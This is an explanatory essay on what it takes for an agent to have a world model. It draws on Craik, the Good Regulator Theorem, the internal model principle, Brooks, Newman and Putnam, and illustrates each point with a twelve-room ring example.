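# What it takes for an agent to have a world model: causal abstraction, algorithmic efficiency and task relevance

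## What is meant by saying that an agent has a model of its environment?

A world model is something inside an agent, whether an animal, a robot or a computer program, that represents the agent's surroundings and helps the agent deal with them. Psychologists attribute such models to people and animals, engineers build them into machine controllers, and AI researchers look for them in neural networks. A chess program that works through the possible replies before it moves has a model of the game. Most people would say that a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has no model of the room. Well-informed people disagree about many systems between these two, partly over how the systems work and partly over what "having a model" means.

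### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik hypothesized that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. With such a model, the organism could try out several actions, choose the best, and react to a danger before meeting it. Craik's main example was designing a bridge that will bear a train. An engineer could build bridges and run trains over them, but could instead translate the situation into symbols, derive other symbols from them by reasoning, and translate the result back into an expectation about the bridge. Although the engineer's head contains no bridge, this process gives roughly the same result as the experiment would have.

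These steps don't require a mind. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, goes through the same ones: the positions of its gears represent the tide, the mechanism turns, and the operator reads the new positions as a water level. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it works because it adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum rises and falls as the water does. Craik defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, but he required the two to work alike only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". They must differ somewhere outside those aspects, since the model is a different thing from its original.

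Resemblance is symmetric, however, so if the pulleys in Kelvin's machine resemble the tide, the tide also resembles the pulleys. Yet nobody calls the North Sea a model of the machine. Craik thought the only logical distinction between a model and its original was that the model is cheaper, faster and more convenient to use. For example, shipbuilders used a small model in a tank to help design the Queen Mary because testing plans on full-size liners would have been slower and more expensive.

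Readers still disagree about how closely Craik required a model to resemble its original. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, take him to require only that the two have the same input-output relations, and note that the tide predictor has no structural resemblance to the earth and the moon. Johnson-Laird's own theory of mental models, which arose independently more than 25 years after Craik's, also requires the parts of the model to correspond to the parts of the situation as far as possible. A Cambridge thesis, *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, instead draws from Craik an account in which models exploit structural similarity to their targets. The tide predictor gives some support to both readings, since no wheel in it stands for the moon, but the oscillations it adds up have counterparts in the tide. The choice of reading matters because two devices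 with the same input-output relations can work differently inside, and may then respond differently when someone changes an internal part.

### Agent, environment and a ring of twelve rooms

Craik wrote without equations. The usual vocabulary now comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents this vocabulary in its standard form.

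The agent receives observations from its environment and chooses actions, and the environment changes in response and produces the next observation. A state is a full description of the agent or the environment at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. The agent usually observes only part of the environment's state. The transition function T(s, a) is the rule that gives the next state from the present state s and the action a. When chance plays a role, it gives a probability for each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed and, in some settings, a goal that someone has given it.

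One example is a robot in a building of twelve rooms, arranged in a circle and numbered 0 to 11, with a charger in room 0. At each step the robot can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay. Each room also has a lamp that flips with probability one half at each step, whatever the robot does. The robot can read the number on the wall of its current room and see that room's lamp, but it cannot see the other eleven lamps.

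A full state of this environment specifies where the robot is and which lamps are on. There are 12 positions and 2^12 = 4,096 lamp patterns, which makes 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 states. The transition function has two parts that do not affect each other. Moving clockwise adds one to the robot's position, moving anticlockwise subtracts one, and staying leaves it unchanged, with room 11 next to room 0. After any step all 4,096 lamp patterns are equally likely, so the robot can only guess the next pattern, however long it has watched the lamps. Position is therefore the only part of the state that follows a rule the robot can learn and use.

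One good policy for reaching the charger is to go anticlockwise in rooms 1 to 6, go clockwise in rooms 7 to 11, and stay in room 0. A table with twelve entries, one for each room, can hold this policy. The table is enough for the agent to reach the charger, but it contains no information about where any move leads.

### Tracking the present and predicting the future

If the robot copies the number on the wall into a register in its memory, the register holds a state model, which is something inside the agent that tracks the environment's state without predicting what follows. This one tracks only the robot's position and ignores the lamps. A predictive model is something inside the agent that gives the results of possible actions, and so approximates the transition function. For the ring, this can be a table with 36 entries, one for each combination of room and action. A robot in room 9 with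 this table can work out, before moving, that going clockwise passes through rooms 10 and 11 and reaches the charger in three steps, and that going anticlockwise takes nine. If its destination changes to room 4, the robot can still use the table, but the charger policy is useless.

By Craik's standard, only the second robot has a model, because it can try out an action without performing it. Many writers use the word for the first as well. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities, and a well-kept register fits that description. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds the same split in the recent literature, between models for understanding the current state of the world and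 models for predicting what comes next. Either kind can fail without the other. A system may infer the right compact state but generate poor images from it, while a video generator may produce lifelike futures but lose track of everything out of view. The team treats prediction as support for understanding.

The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If the numbers were taken off the walls, the robot would have to keep its register up to date by counting its own moves, adding one whenever it goes clockwise. A predictive model of position contains the same rule. But the robot may still have no way to feed the register a move that it has not made. Whether the rule amounts to a predictive model therefore depends as much on how it is connected to the rest of the robot as on the arithmetic.

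Some predictive models cover only what usually happens, and stronger ones also cover what would happen if something were changed. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives an illustration from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Neither can show how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were five percent heavier, which requires a simulator that includes the forces. Similarly, suppose the robot in the ring goes clockwise at every step for a year, and a program learns from the recordings that the next room is always one higher. Its predictions about position are perfect until the robot turns round. The program has learned from observation what usually follows, but nothing about what follows an intervention, the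 setting of a variable from outside. A predictive model in the full sense must cover the actions the agent could take as well as those it habitually takes.

### Behaving like the environment and standing for it

Craik's phrase "works in the same way" has a precise counterpart in mathematics. An abstraction map is a function from detailed states to coarser ones, which merges states whose differences are to be ignored. In the ring, let f be the map that forgets the lamps and keeps the room number. There are now two routes from a full state before a move to a room number after it:

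```
(room 11, lamps)  ---- go clockwise ---->  (room 0, new lamps)
       |                                           |
  forget lamps                                forget lamps
       |                                           |
       v                                           v
      11          -------- add one ------->        0
```

One route goes along the top and then down: let the real environment take its step, then forget the lamps. The other goes down and then along the bottom: forget the lamps first, then take the step in the small model. Both arrive at 0. When the two routes agree for every state and every action, mathematicians say that the square commutes, and the map f is a homomorphism, a map that preserves dynamics. In symbols, with t for the transition function of the small model,

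f(T(s, a)) = t(f(s), a).

The lamps make T(s, a) a uniform distribution over 4,096 states, but all of these states have the same room number, so the equation holds whichever one occurs. Craik's three steps follow much the same path. Translation goes down, reasoning goes along the bottom, and retranslation brings the result back up to be compared with the event.

Some ways of merging states fail the test. Suppose the rooms are divided into a near half, 0 to 5, and a far half, 6 to 11. Going clockwise from room 2 leaves the robot in the near half, but going clockwise from room 5 takes it into the far half. Knowing that the robot is in the near half and moves clockwise therefore doesn't determine which half it ends up in, so no small model with these two states can make the square commute. Merging the rooms into even and odd passes the test, because every move switches between the two and staying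 put changes neither. The resulting two-state model makes no errors, but it doesn't help the robot find the charger.

Real models would rarely pass such an exact test. *World model*, an entry on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), concludes that the homomorphism is usually too strict as a definition. It proposes an error parameter, which sets how much the results of the two routes may differ before the smaller system no longer counts as a model. The mathematics does not determine how large this parameter may be, so that has to be chosen separately.

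A homomorphism shows that one system behaves like a coarse version of another. But when many people say that an agent has a model, they mean that its inner states stand for conditions outside it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call the first "being a model" and the second "having a model", terms they take from Seth and Tsakiris. For *being* a model, the map runs from the environment to the agent, as f runs from full states to room numbers. If a wheel with twelve settings inside the robot turned one notch whenever the robot changed rooms, the wheel would behave as the robot's position does. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby also used this sense when they claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

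For *having* a model, the map runs the other way. An interpretation map assigns to each of the agent's internal states the environment state, or set of states, that it is said to stand for. The register's content "3" stands for the 4,096 full states in which the robot is in room 3, with the lamps in any pattern. Virgo and colleagues require that these sets change as a belief should. When an input moves the agent to a new internal state, the new state's set must fit what the old set, the environment's dynamics and the input together allow.

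The wheel satisfies both descriptions, and Virgo and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that, in senses close to theirs, being a model implies having one. But having a model does not imply being one. A robot with only one internal state can have a model if an observer interprets that state as standing for all 49,152 possibilities at once. This interpretation is never wrong, but only because it doesn't rule out any of the possibilities.

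In some literatures, the intended sense is clearly "being" a model. According to the free energy principle, living things persist by keeping their sensory surprises low, and *The Markov blankets of life* concludes from this that over evolutionary time an organism "will become a model of its environment". This claim is about the build and habits of the whole organism, and does not require it to contain a part that it consults before acting. Virgo and colleagues concede that someone could class their own notion as "being" a model, because on their account an observer supplies part of the interpretation.

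### What people call a world model in 2026

The current literature inherits all these ambiguities and adds another, because video generators are now also called world models. Zhu gives the broadest of three definitions from 2026, calling a world model a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in order to support understanding, prediction or decision-making. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines it as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computational resources. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reserves the term for learned or partly learned operators that support "intervention-aware transition queries", meaning that they can be used to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action.

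These definitions give different results for three devices in the ring: a learned version of the register, a learned version of the 36-entry table, and a video generator that produces convincing footage of a robot moving among flickering lamps but takes no account of actions. Zhu's definition includes all three. The Shanghai definition excludes the register, which contains no transitions, but includes the table and, as worded, the generator, although the same paper later says that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention. The definition from Chu and colleagues includes only the table.

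Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace how the term broadened. In reinforcement learning it meant a compact predictive model for choosing actions, and nobody expected it to produce realistic images. As video generation improved, researchers began training on video, which is plentiful, because recordings that label each action and its outcome are scarce. They kept the name, and Yu and colleagues now count six different things called world models. Yu and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading, on which a world model must be one that can be used to answer questions about the results of actions, from a broad one, on which it need only predict or generate future states. They accept both readings, but object to papers that use evidence gathered under the broad one, such as scores for the realism of video, to settle a question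 under the narrow one. The confusion causes a practical problem in robotics. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reports that the models that drive action are seldom scored on the standard measures of generation, and that the generative models that are scored on them seldom control anything in a closed loop, which makes the two hard to compare.

A formal definition does not necessarily solve the problem. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a distribution over starting states, and shows that every language model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time fits this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition function appends the token to the text. The proof is correct, but the transition function would be the same for a system that typed at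 random. According to the paper, all the content is in the policy, the rule for choosing the next token. Fitting this definition is therefore no evidence that a system contains information about anything beyond its own text.

The three definitions agree more than the dispute over video suggests. Each requires something inside a system to correspond to something outside it, but none requires a complete copy. In each paper, what a model can leave out depends on its use. Zhu refers to the information that prediction and decisions need, the Shanghai team refers to what physical reasoning and control require, and Chu and colleagues measure a model's value by the decisions it makes possible. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a representation used only to determine whether a drawer will open can omit the texture of the wood, but it must preserve the possibility that the drawer is latched.

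### Three requirements

These common elements are close to those in *From task structures to world models*, where Yildirim and Paul (2023) ask in what sense language models have knowledge. They describe world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real processes, represent it in "algorithmically efficient forms", and trade precision against the demands of the task. Mitchell finds the same elements in several informal definitions from the AI literature. Craik had already included them all when he asked for a similar relation-structure, cheapness and speed, and likeness in the aspects under consideration. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer related terms for separating neural networks' models that are learned, emergent, causal and nontrivial from those that are not.

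To have a model of its environment, an agent must contain something that meets three requirements. Causal abstraction requires it to mirror the causal structure of the environment at some level of detail. Algorithmic efficiency requires the agent to store and run it with little enough memory and computation for it to count as a model. Task relevance requires it to contain the distinctions on which success at the agent's tasks depends, in a form the agent uses.

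The ring shows why one might want all three. The twelve-entry policy is efficient and takes the robot to the charger, but it does not contain the result of any action. The even-odd model gives the correct result for every action and needs only two states, but a robot that relied on it would never find room 0. A table of the complete transition function contains everything the robot could need, but it has 147,456 rows, one for each full state and action, and each row lists 4,096 equally likely outcomes. The smaller table gives the same information about position in 36 entries.

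## Must anything that controls its environment well contain a model of it?

Checking whether an agent meets the three requirements means looking inside it, which is hard with a brain or a large neural network. If nothing could control its environment well without a model of it, we could instead infer that an animal or a machine has a model from its success. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, but what they proved is much weaker than the title. They wanted to assure engineers that building a model first is never a waste of time, and to found a "theoretical neurology", since a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to form models of its surroundings. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists recent work in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cites the theorem for conclusions of this kind.

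### The Good Regulator Theorem

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system to be controlled, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on R and S. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes the flight of the bird and the motion of the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

Conant and Ashby first describe a good regulator as one that keeps Z within a set of acceptable outcomes. For the proof they switch to another standard, on which a regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a variable is:

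H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy is zero when the outcome never varies. Suppose the robot in the twelve-room ring stands in room 0, and at each step someone pushes it one room clockwise, one room anticlockwise or not at all, with equal probability. The robot sees the push coming and can answer it with a move. S is the push, R is the answer and Z is the room where the robot ends up. If the robot never answers, it ends up in room 11, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it answers every push with the opposite move, it always ends up in room 0 and the entropy is zero.

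Now take a robot that counters both kinds of push but, when nobody pushes, tosses a coin to decide between staying and going clockwise. It ends up in room 0 with probability 5/6 and in room 1 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. All of this entropy comes from the coin toss, and the proof generalizes the point in a lemma. Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes produces an outcome with overall probability p₁ and sometimes another with overall probability p₂, where p₁ is at least as large as p₂. If the regulator shifts a little probability from the action that leads to the rarer outcome to the action that leads to the more common one, the entropy changes at the rate log₂(p₂/p₁), which is negative once the two probabilities differ. (Entropy is a concave function, so making two probabilities more unequal while keeping their sum fixed always lowers it.)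 An optimal regulator already has minimal entropy, so no such shift can be possible. Therefore, for each state of the system, every action that an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome.

An optimal regulator can still choose at random among actions that have the same result. Conant and Ashby count such randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by picking one action for each state. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions R are a deterministic function of the system's states S, which is why they call the regulator a model of the system.

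Even with that meaning of "model", the proof does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede that a noisy one can do just as well. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise need not be the simplest to build, since removing the noise may take extra work. The entropy standard also ignores whether the outcome is any good. If a robot starts in room 6 and counters every push, it stays there forever, and the outcome has zero entropy even though the robot's battery runs out. The proof also lets the regulator respond to S directly, so it does not address how the regulator finds out the state of the system.

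### The putter that cannot miss

The bigger weakness is that a function may give the same output for every input. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that always slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole. S is the hole's location, R is the putter's angle, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. Since every angle works, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a good regulator, and no regulator could be simpler. Its angle is a constant, and so deterministic, function of the hole's location. The putter is therefore a model of that location by Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could learn anything about the hole from it.

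A function whose output varies can be nearly as trivial a model as a constant one. The twelve-entry charger policy predicts nothing, but it meets the theorem's definition of a model, which requires only that the policy respond to the same state in the same way each time.

Conant and Ashby went through half a dozen mathematical definitions of similarity between systems and acknowledged that one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. They still thought their own case was natural enough to deserve a theorem, and it may be, but the theorem is more about noise than about models.

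### When the goal arrives after the evidence

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, tries to recover the claim in the original theorem's title. He gives the regulator an observation X that carries information about S, instead of S itself, and judges it by expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Two observations that justify the same probabilities for S pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation will act the same way after both. It therefore behaves as if it worked out the probability of each state, discarded the observation and acted on the probabilities alone.

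Replacing entropy with expected utility makes the proof easier. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, a regulator that maximizes expected utility after each observation also maximizes it overall. Minimizing entropy after each observation need not minimize it overall, because an outcome's effect on the total entropy depends on how often that outcome occurs after the other observations. Wentworth left open whether the result holds for entropy.

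But a table that maps observations directly to actions would behave identically to such a device without containing an estimate of S. Wentworth's main contribution is a setting in which the regulator can't rely on such a table. The regulator first observes X, then keeps only a memory M of it. Later, a second input, Y, determines which "game" the regulator is playing, meaning how its action and the state will combine to produce the outcome. The regulator then chooses its action from M and Y.

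Suppose the robot in the ring reads the number on the wall and sees whether its room's lamp is on, and then someone covers the number. Later the robot receives a destination and has to make the first move of a shortest route. If the destination is always the charger, three memory states are enough, one each for going clockwise, going anticlockwise and staying. If the destination can be any of the twelve rooms, the robot needs twelve states, one for each room. With fewer, at least two rooms would share a state. When the destination was one of those two, the robot should stay if it was already there and move if it was in the other, but its memory wouldn't distinguish them, so it would sometimes fail. Remembering the lamp as well would take twenty-four states, but the robot doesn't need to, because the lamp doesn't affect any of the routes. The smallest memory that always allows a correct first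 move therefore holds only the room number.

The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations justify different probabilities for S but leave the regulator with the same memory, it must act the same way after both. In some game the best actions after the two observations differ, so the regulator isn't optimal. If the observations justify the same probabilities but leave different memories, the regulator stores a distinction it doesn't need. Memories and probability distributions over S therefore match one to one.

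This depends on demanding conditions. The regulator must play optimally, keep information from an earlier time until it decides, and store as little as optimal play allows. The possible games must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities matters in at least one of them. If the robot didn't have to minimize its memory, it could keep a photograph of the wall. One could recover the room number from the photograph, but nobody would call it a model of the robot's position. And if there are few games, the memory shrinks to what is useful in those games, as it did when the charger was the only destination.

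Even when all the conditions hold, they guarantee only a state model. The robot's memory has to track where it is, and if S includes an unknown fact about how the environment works, such as whether the doors open clockwise only, the memory must contain that fact too. The later stage, which combines this memory with a destination, could use the 36-entry table of results to plan a route, or it could use a table of 144 reactions, one for each combination of room and destination. Wentworth's proof allows either. Later theorems by Richens and colleagues, which also assume success at many goals, concern the transition function itself.

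### Controllers that keep time with the world

Control engineers have a different principle with a similar name. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved that a feedback regulator must incorporate a "dynamic model" of the outside world it is designed to respond to. Versions from that decade mostly covered special classes of system, such as linear ones. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated the principle for plain sets and functions. Informally, a good controller "incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track.

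The exosystem is the outside source of signals or disturbances, the plant is the thing under control, and the controller acts on the plant. Suppose a cleaning trolley moves one room clockwise around the ring at each step, and the robot has to be in the same room as the trolley. The trolley is the exosystem, the robot's body is the plant, and the controller is a register that can hold a number from 0 to 11. The robot waits with its own room number in the register until the trolley arrives, which takes at most eleven steps. From then on, the register adds one at each step, and the robot moves clockwise to the room with that number.

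The principle rests on four assumptions, which Thobani puts roughly as follows.

- Internal stability: the states of the controller and the plant are functions of the state of the exosystem. Once the robot has joined the trolley, the trolley's room fixes both the robot's position and the number in the register.
- Detectability: while control is perfect, the whole sequence of controller states is enough to work out where the exosystem started. A register that runs 4, 5, 6 shows that the trolley began in room 4.
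- Perfect regulation: the system ends up in a set of good states and remains there. Here a state is good if the robot and the trolley share a room.
- Error feedback: as long as the state is good, no error signal arrives, and the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The register adds one without consulting anything.

The conclusion is that the controller runs on its own transition rule, and that different states of the exosystem always go with different states of the controller. The register therefore goes through its numbers as the trolley goes through the rooms, and someone who could see only the register would always know where the trolley was. This conclusion is much stronger than that of the Good Regulator Theorem, because a fixed putter would not satisfy it whenever the exosystem has more than one state.

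To prove this, suppose two different exosystem states could occur with the same controller state. During perfect regulation, the controller's later states depend only on its current state, so they would be the same in both cases. The sequence of controller states could not then be used to tell which state the exosystem had been in, but detectability means that it can. Each controller state therefore occurs with only one exosystem state.

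Thobani points out that the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Error feedback and perfect regulation imply that the controller runs by itself, and internal stability implies that there is a function from the exosystem's states to the controller's. The only remaining step is to prove that this function never maps two exosystem states to the same controller state, which follows quickly from detectability.

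Suppose a simpler robot has no register, only the rule "go clockwise whenever the trolley is here". It follows the trolley just as perfectly, but its controller has only one state and mirrors nothing. The principle doesn't cover this robot because it requires detectability, which fails when the controller never changes, since the trolley's starting position can't be inferred from it. The two robots are equally successful, so the principle's conclusion comes from its assumption about the controller's internal workings. Thobani also argues that even a bicycle's suspension and a rock on a beach can meet the principle's criteria.

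The principle also concerns a limited kind of model. The trolley moves by its own rule whatever the robot does, so a register that keeps time with it predicts only the trolley's motion. The four assumptions do not require the controller to represent the results of actions it might take.

### Success as a set of beliefs

Virgo and colleagues drop nearly all these assumptions by asking whether a regulator has a model instead of whether it is one. They prove that every good regulator has a model, in their sense of the phrase.

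They begin with a good set, which contains the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. For a thermostat, these could be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A system that starts in the good set may drift out of it, so they define a regulating set as a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

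An interpretation map ψ assigns each agent state x the set ψ(x) of environment states that x stands for. The map is a consistent belief map if, whenever the agent acts in a state x and then makes an observation, the set for its next state contains every environment state that could follow from one in ψ(x), given that action and observation. The set may contain other states too, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

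To build such a map from a regulating set, let ψ(x) contain every environment state y that appears together with x in the regulating set. Suppose the agent and environment go from x and y to x′ and y′ in one step. The system never leaves the regulating set, so x′ and y′ also appear together in it, and y′ is in ψ(x′), which is all the test requires. Since the regulating set lies within the good set, the goal is met for every environment state in ψ(x). The argument also works in reverse, so succeeding is equivalent to having suitable "beliefs" of this kind.

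The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and its only other assumption is that the agent regulates successfully. It applies to agents that see little of their environment, and even to an organism that regulates only its own body temperature. On this account, such an organism has a model of the world around it.

Because the theorem assumes so little, it can't guarantee much. Ignoring the lamps, suppose the robot copies each wall number into a register, follows the charger policy, and succeeds as long as it stays within two rooms of the charger. One regulating set contains the five pairs in which the register is correct. Under this set, "1" stands for room 1. The largest regulating set also contains pairs in which the register is wrong but does no harm. If the register reads 1 when the robot is in room 11, 0 or 2, the robot goes one room anticlockwise, stays within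 two rooms of the charger, and reads the correct number off the next wall. Under this larger set, "1" stands for four rooms and "0" for all five. Both interpretations are compatible with the robot's success, and Virgo and colleagues leave the choice between them to the observer.

An agent can be interpreted as a model of an environment it isn't in. A thermostat that would work in both a cottage and an office block can be interpreted as a model of each, wherever it is installed.

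Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as an extreme case. It has one state, no sensors and no choice of action, but it keeps the door open, so it is a good regulator and, by the theorem, has a model. Its single state stands for the entire regulating set, which here means every state of the door and its surroundings from which the door will stay open. The doorstop's "belief" is that the current state is in this set, and since that remains true at every step, the belief never needs updating. They call this interpretation trivial and see no reason to take it seriously. Their opposite extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left, and whose internal states have to change with the evidence.

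Virgo and colleagues explain the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby by saying that the models in these cases are trivial. A doorstop then has a model just as a detective does, and the interesting question becomes how trivial the model is. Virgo and colleagues think this depends on how far an agent is "intertwined" with its environment, but they do not offer a way to measure that. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical advice to start by modelling the system to be controlled, since a designer who needs a doorstop has no reason to model the door first.

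### Doing without a model

Some of those counterexamples are real machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough has little use for a copy. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices collecting drinks cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so the part of the robot that steered the arm didn't have to keep track of whether the hand had reached a can.

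The vehicles in Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) are simpler still. They are thought experiments, and one of the best known has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor slows the wheel on its own side, so a lamp to the left makes the vehicle turn left, towards the lamp. The vehicle slows as the light gets stronger and stops nearby. It has only two wires connecting its sensors to its motors and no record of where the lamp is, yet to an onlooker it seems to look for the lamp and find it.

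This vehicle's wheels respond to the same light in the same way every time, so it has a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Wonham's principle does not cover it, because its motors at rest are in the same state wherever the lamp stands. Virgo and colleagues place such machines between the doorstop and the detective. None of these results gives a reason to think that the vehicle contains a prediction of anything.

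Conant and Ashby would have considered machines like this poor regulators. They called control that waits for an error before correcting it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some variation in the outcome always remains. Their example of better control is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools, whereas a thermostat has to wait until the room is too cold. But the thermostat is inferior only by the entropy standard. If success means staying between 19 and 25 degrees, a thermostat that reacts in time succeeds completely. Whether Brooks's approach is perfect or merely adequate therefore depends on how one defines the task.

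The approach has a limit close to the one Wentworth describes. Brooks's robots can look again whenever they need to know something. The robot in the ring can do the same while the numbers are on the walls, so it needs no memory of its position, even if its destination keeps changing. Once someone covers the numbers, the robot has to keep track of its position in memory.

Predictive models are harder to prove necessary, because a designer or natural selection can build in the right reactions beforehand. Observing the present doesn't show what an untried action would lead to, and in Craik's account an organism needs a small-scale model to react to a danger before meeting it. But an animal can back away from every steep drop without working out what a fall would do. For any fixed goal in the ring, a table of reactions works as well as a table of results.

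## Why is a match between inner states and the world not enough?

Under the definitions behind those theorems, a fixed putter counts as a model and a doorstop counts as having one, because the definitions require only that someone could draw up a suitable map between an agent's states and the world's. A triviality argument against such a definition shows that it also applies to many things it plainly should exclude. Thobani lists three responses. One can reject the definition and look for a better one, reject the concept because it is no longer useful, or accept that the concept applies far more widely than people had supposed.

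Virgo and colleagues accept the consequence for their doorstop. They treat its "belief" as part of a stance that an observer can adopt, but add that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make such a stance possible are real. Thobani instead rejects the definition, arguing that a stronger one is available. Choosing between these responses requires knowing what goes wrong in the trivial cases, which philosophers had studied long before Thobani applied them to control theory.

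### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning how its events are arranged and not what they are like in themselves. Two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman illustrates this with a group of people and a sheet of dots, one for each person, with a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other.

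Newman objected that if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing except how many things the world contains. If we number any twelve things, such as pebbles in a bag, from 0 to 11 and say that each "leads to" the one with the next number, with 11 leading back to 0, they have the same structure as the twelve rooms of the ring under clockwise moves.

Newman thought it easy to answer the objection that "leads to" is a fictitious relation, a mere list of pairs. If someone paints the numbers on the pebbles, "has the next number painted on it" is a real relation with the same structure. Newman's own example was the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets". A defender of Russell would then have to say that the right relation is important and the others are trivial, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only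 which things they connect.

He concluded that structure is informative only if we have already picked out the relation in some other way, and suggested "causal proximity" for Russell's purposes. The same holds for an agent's inner states. It would be informative to learn that they *cause* one another in the same arrangement as the rooms of the ring, but not merely that they can be arranged that way.

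### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) makes a similar argument about computation, against the theory that a mind is whatever implements the right finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers reconstructs Putnam's argument as follows.

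Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks reaches it all the time. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. To make the rock implement an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA. A trolley that starts in room 0 of the ring and moves one room a minute also alternates, between even and odd rooms, so the rock matches the trolley too. The same construction works for every automaton that takes no inputs. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind, because rocks would then have minds.

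Chalmers objects that an implementation must also match what the automaton *would* have done in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is on neither list. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, but the rule never came up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to it. Chalmers doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that A and B are unnatural states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out A and B.

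Two common components, a clock and a dial, fix both faults. A clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial stays in whatever state someone puts it in, as a scratch on a rock does. [2, 1] means the second clock state with the dial at 1. We match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to A, B, A and so on, and match the sequence that begins with [1, 2] to C and its successors. From any state, the object then moves to one that matches the correct successor. Chalmers uses this to prove that everything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

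Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Their states form unbranching sequences that end in loops, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to them. A clock that ignores its inputs can't track the branches that inputs create, but a complete record of past inputs can. Chalmers shows that an object with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same relation between inputs and outputs as the object.

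For example, suppose the robot on the ring starts in room 3 and records each move but never adds the moves up. The log "clockwise, clockwise, anticlockwise" matches room 4, and each possible next entry produces a log that matches the correct next room. Taken literally, the definition implies that the log tracks the robot's position perfectly and would have done so for any other moves. Yet after ten moves there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible logs, and finding out which room one of them matches requires adding up its moves, which the robot never did.

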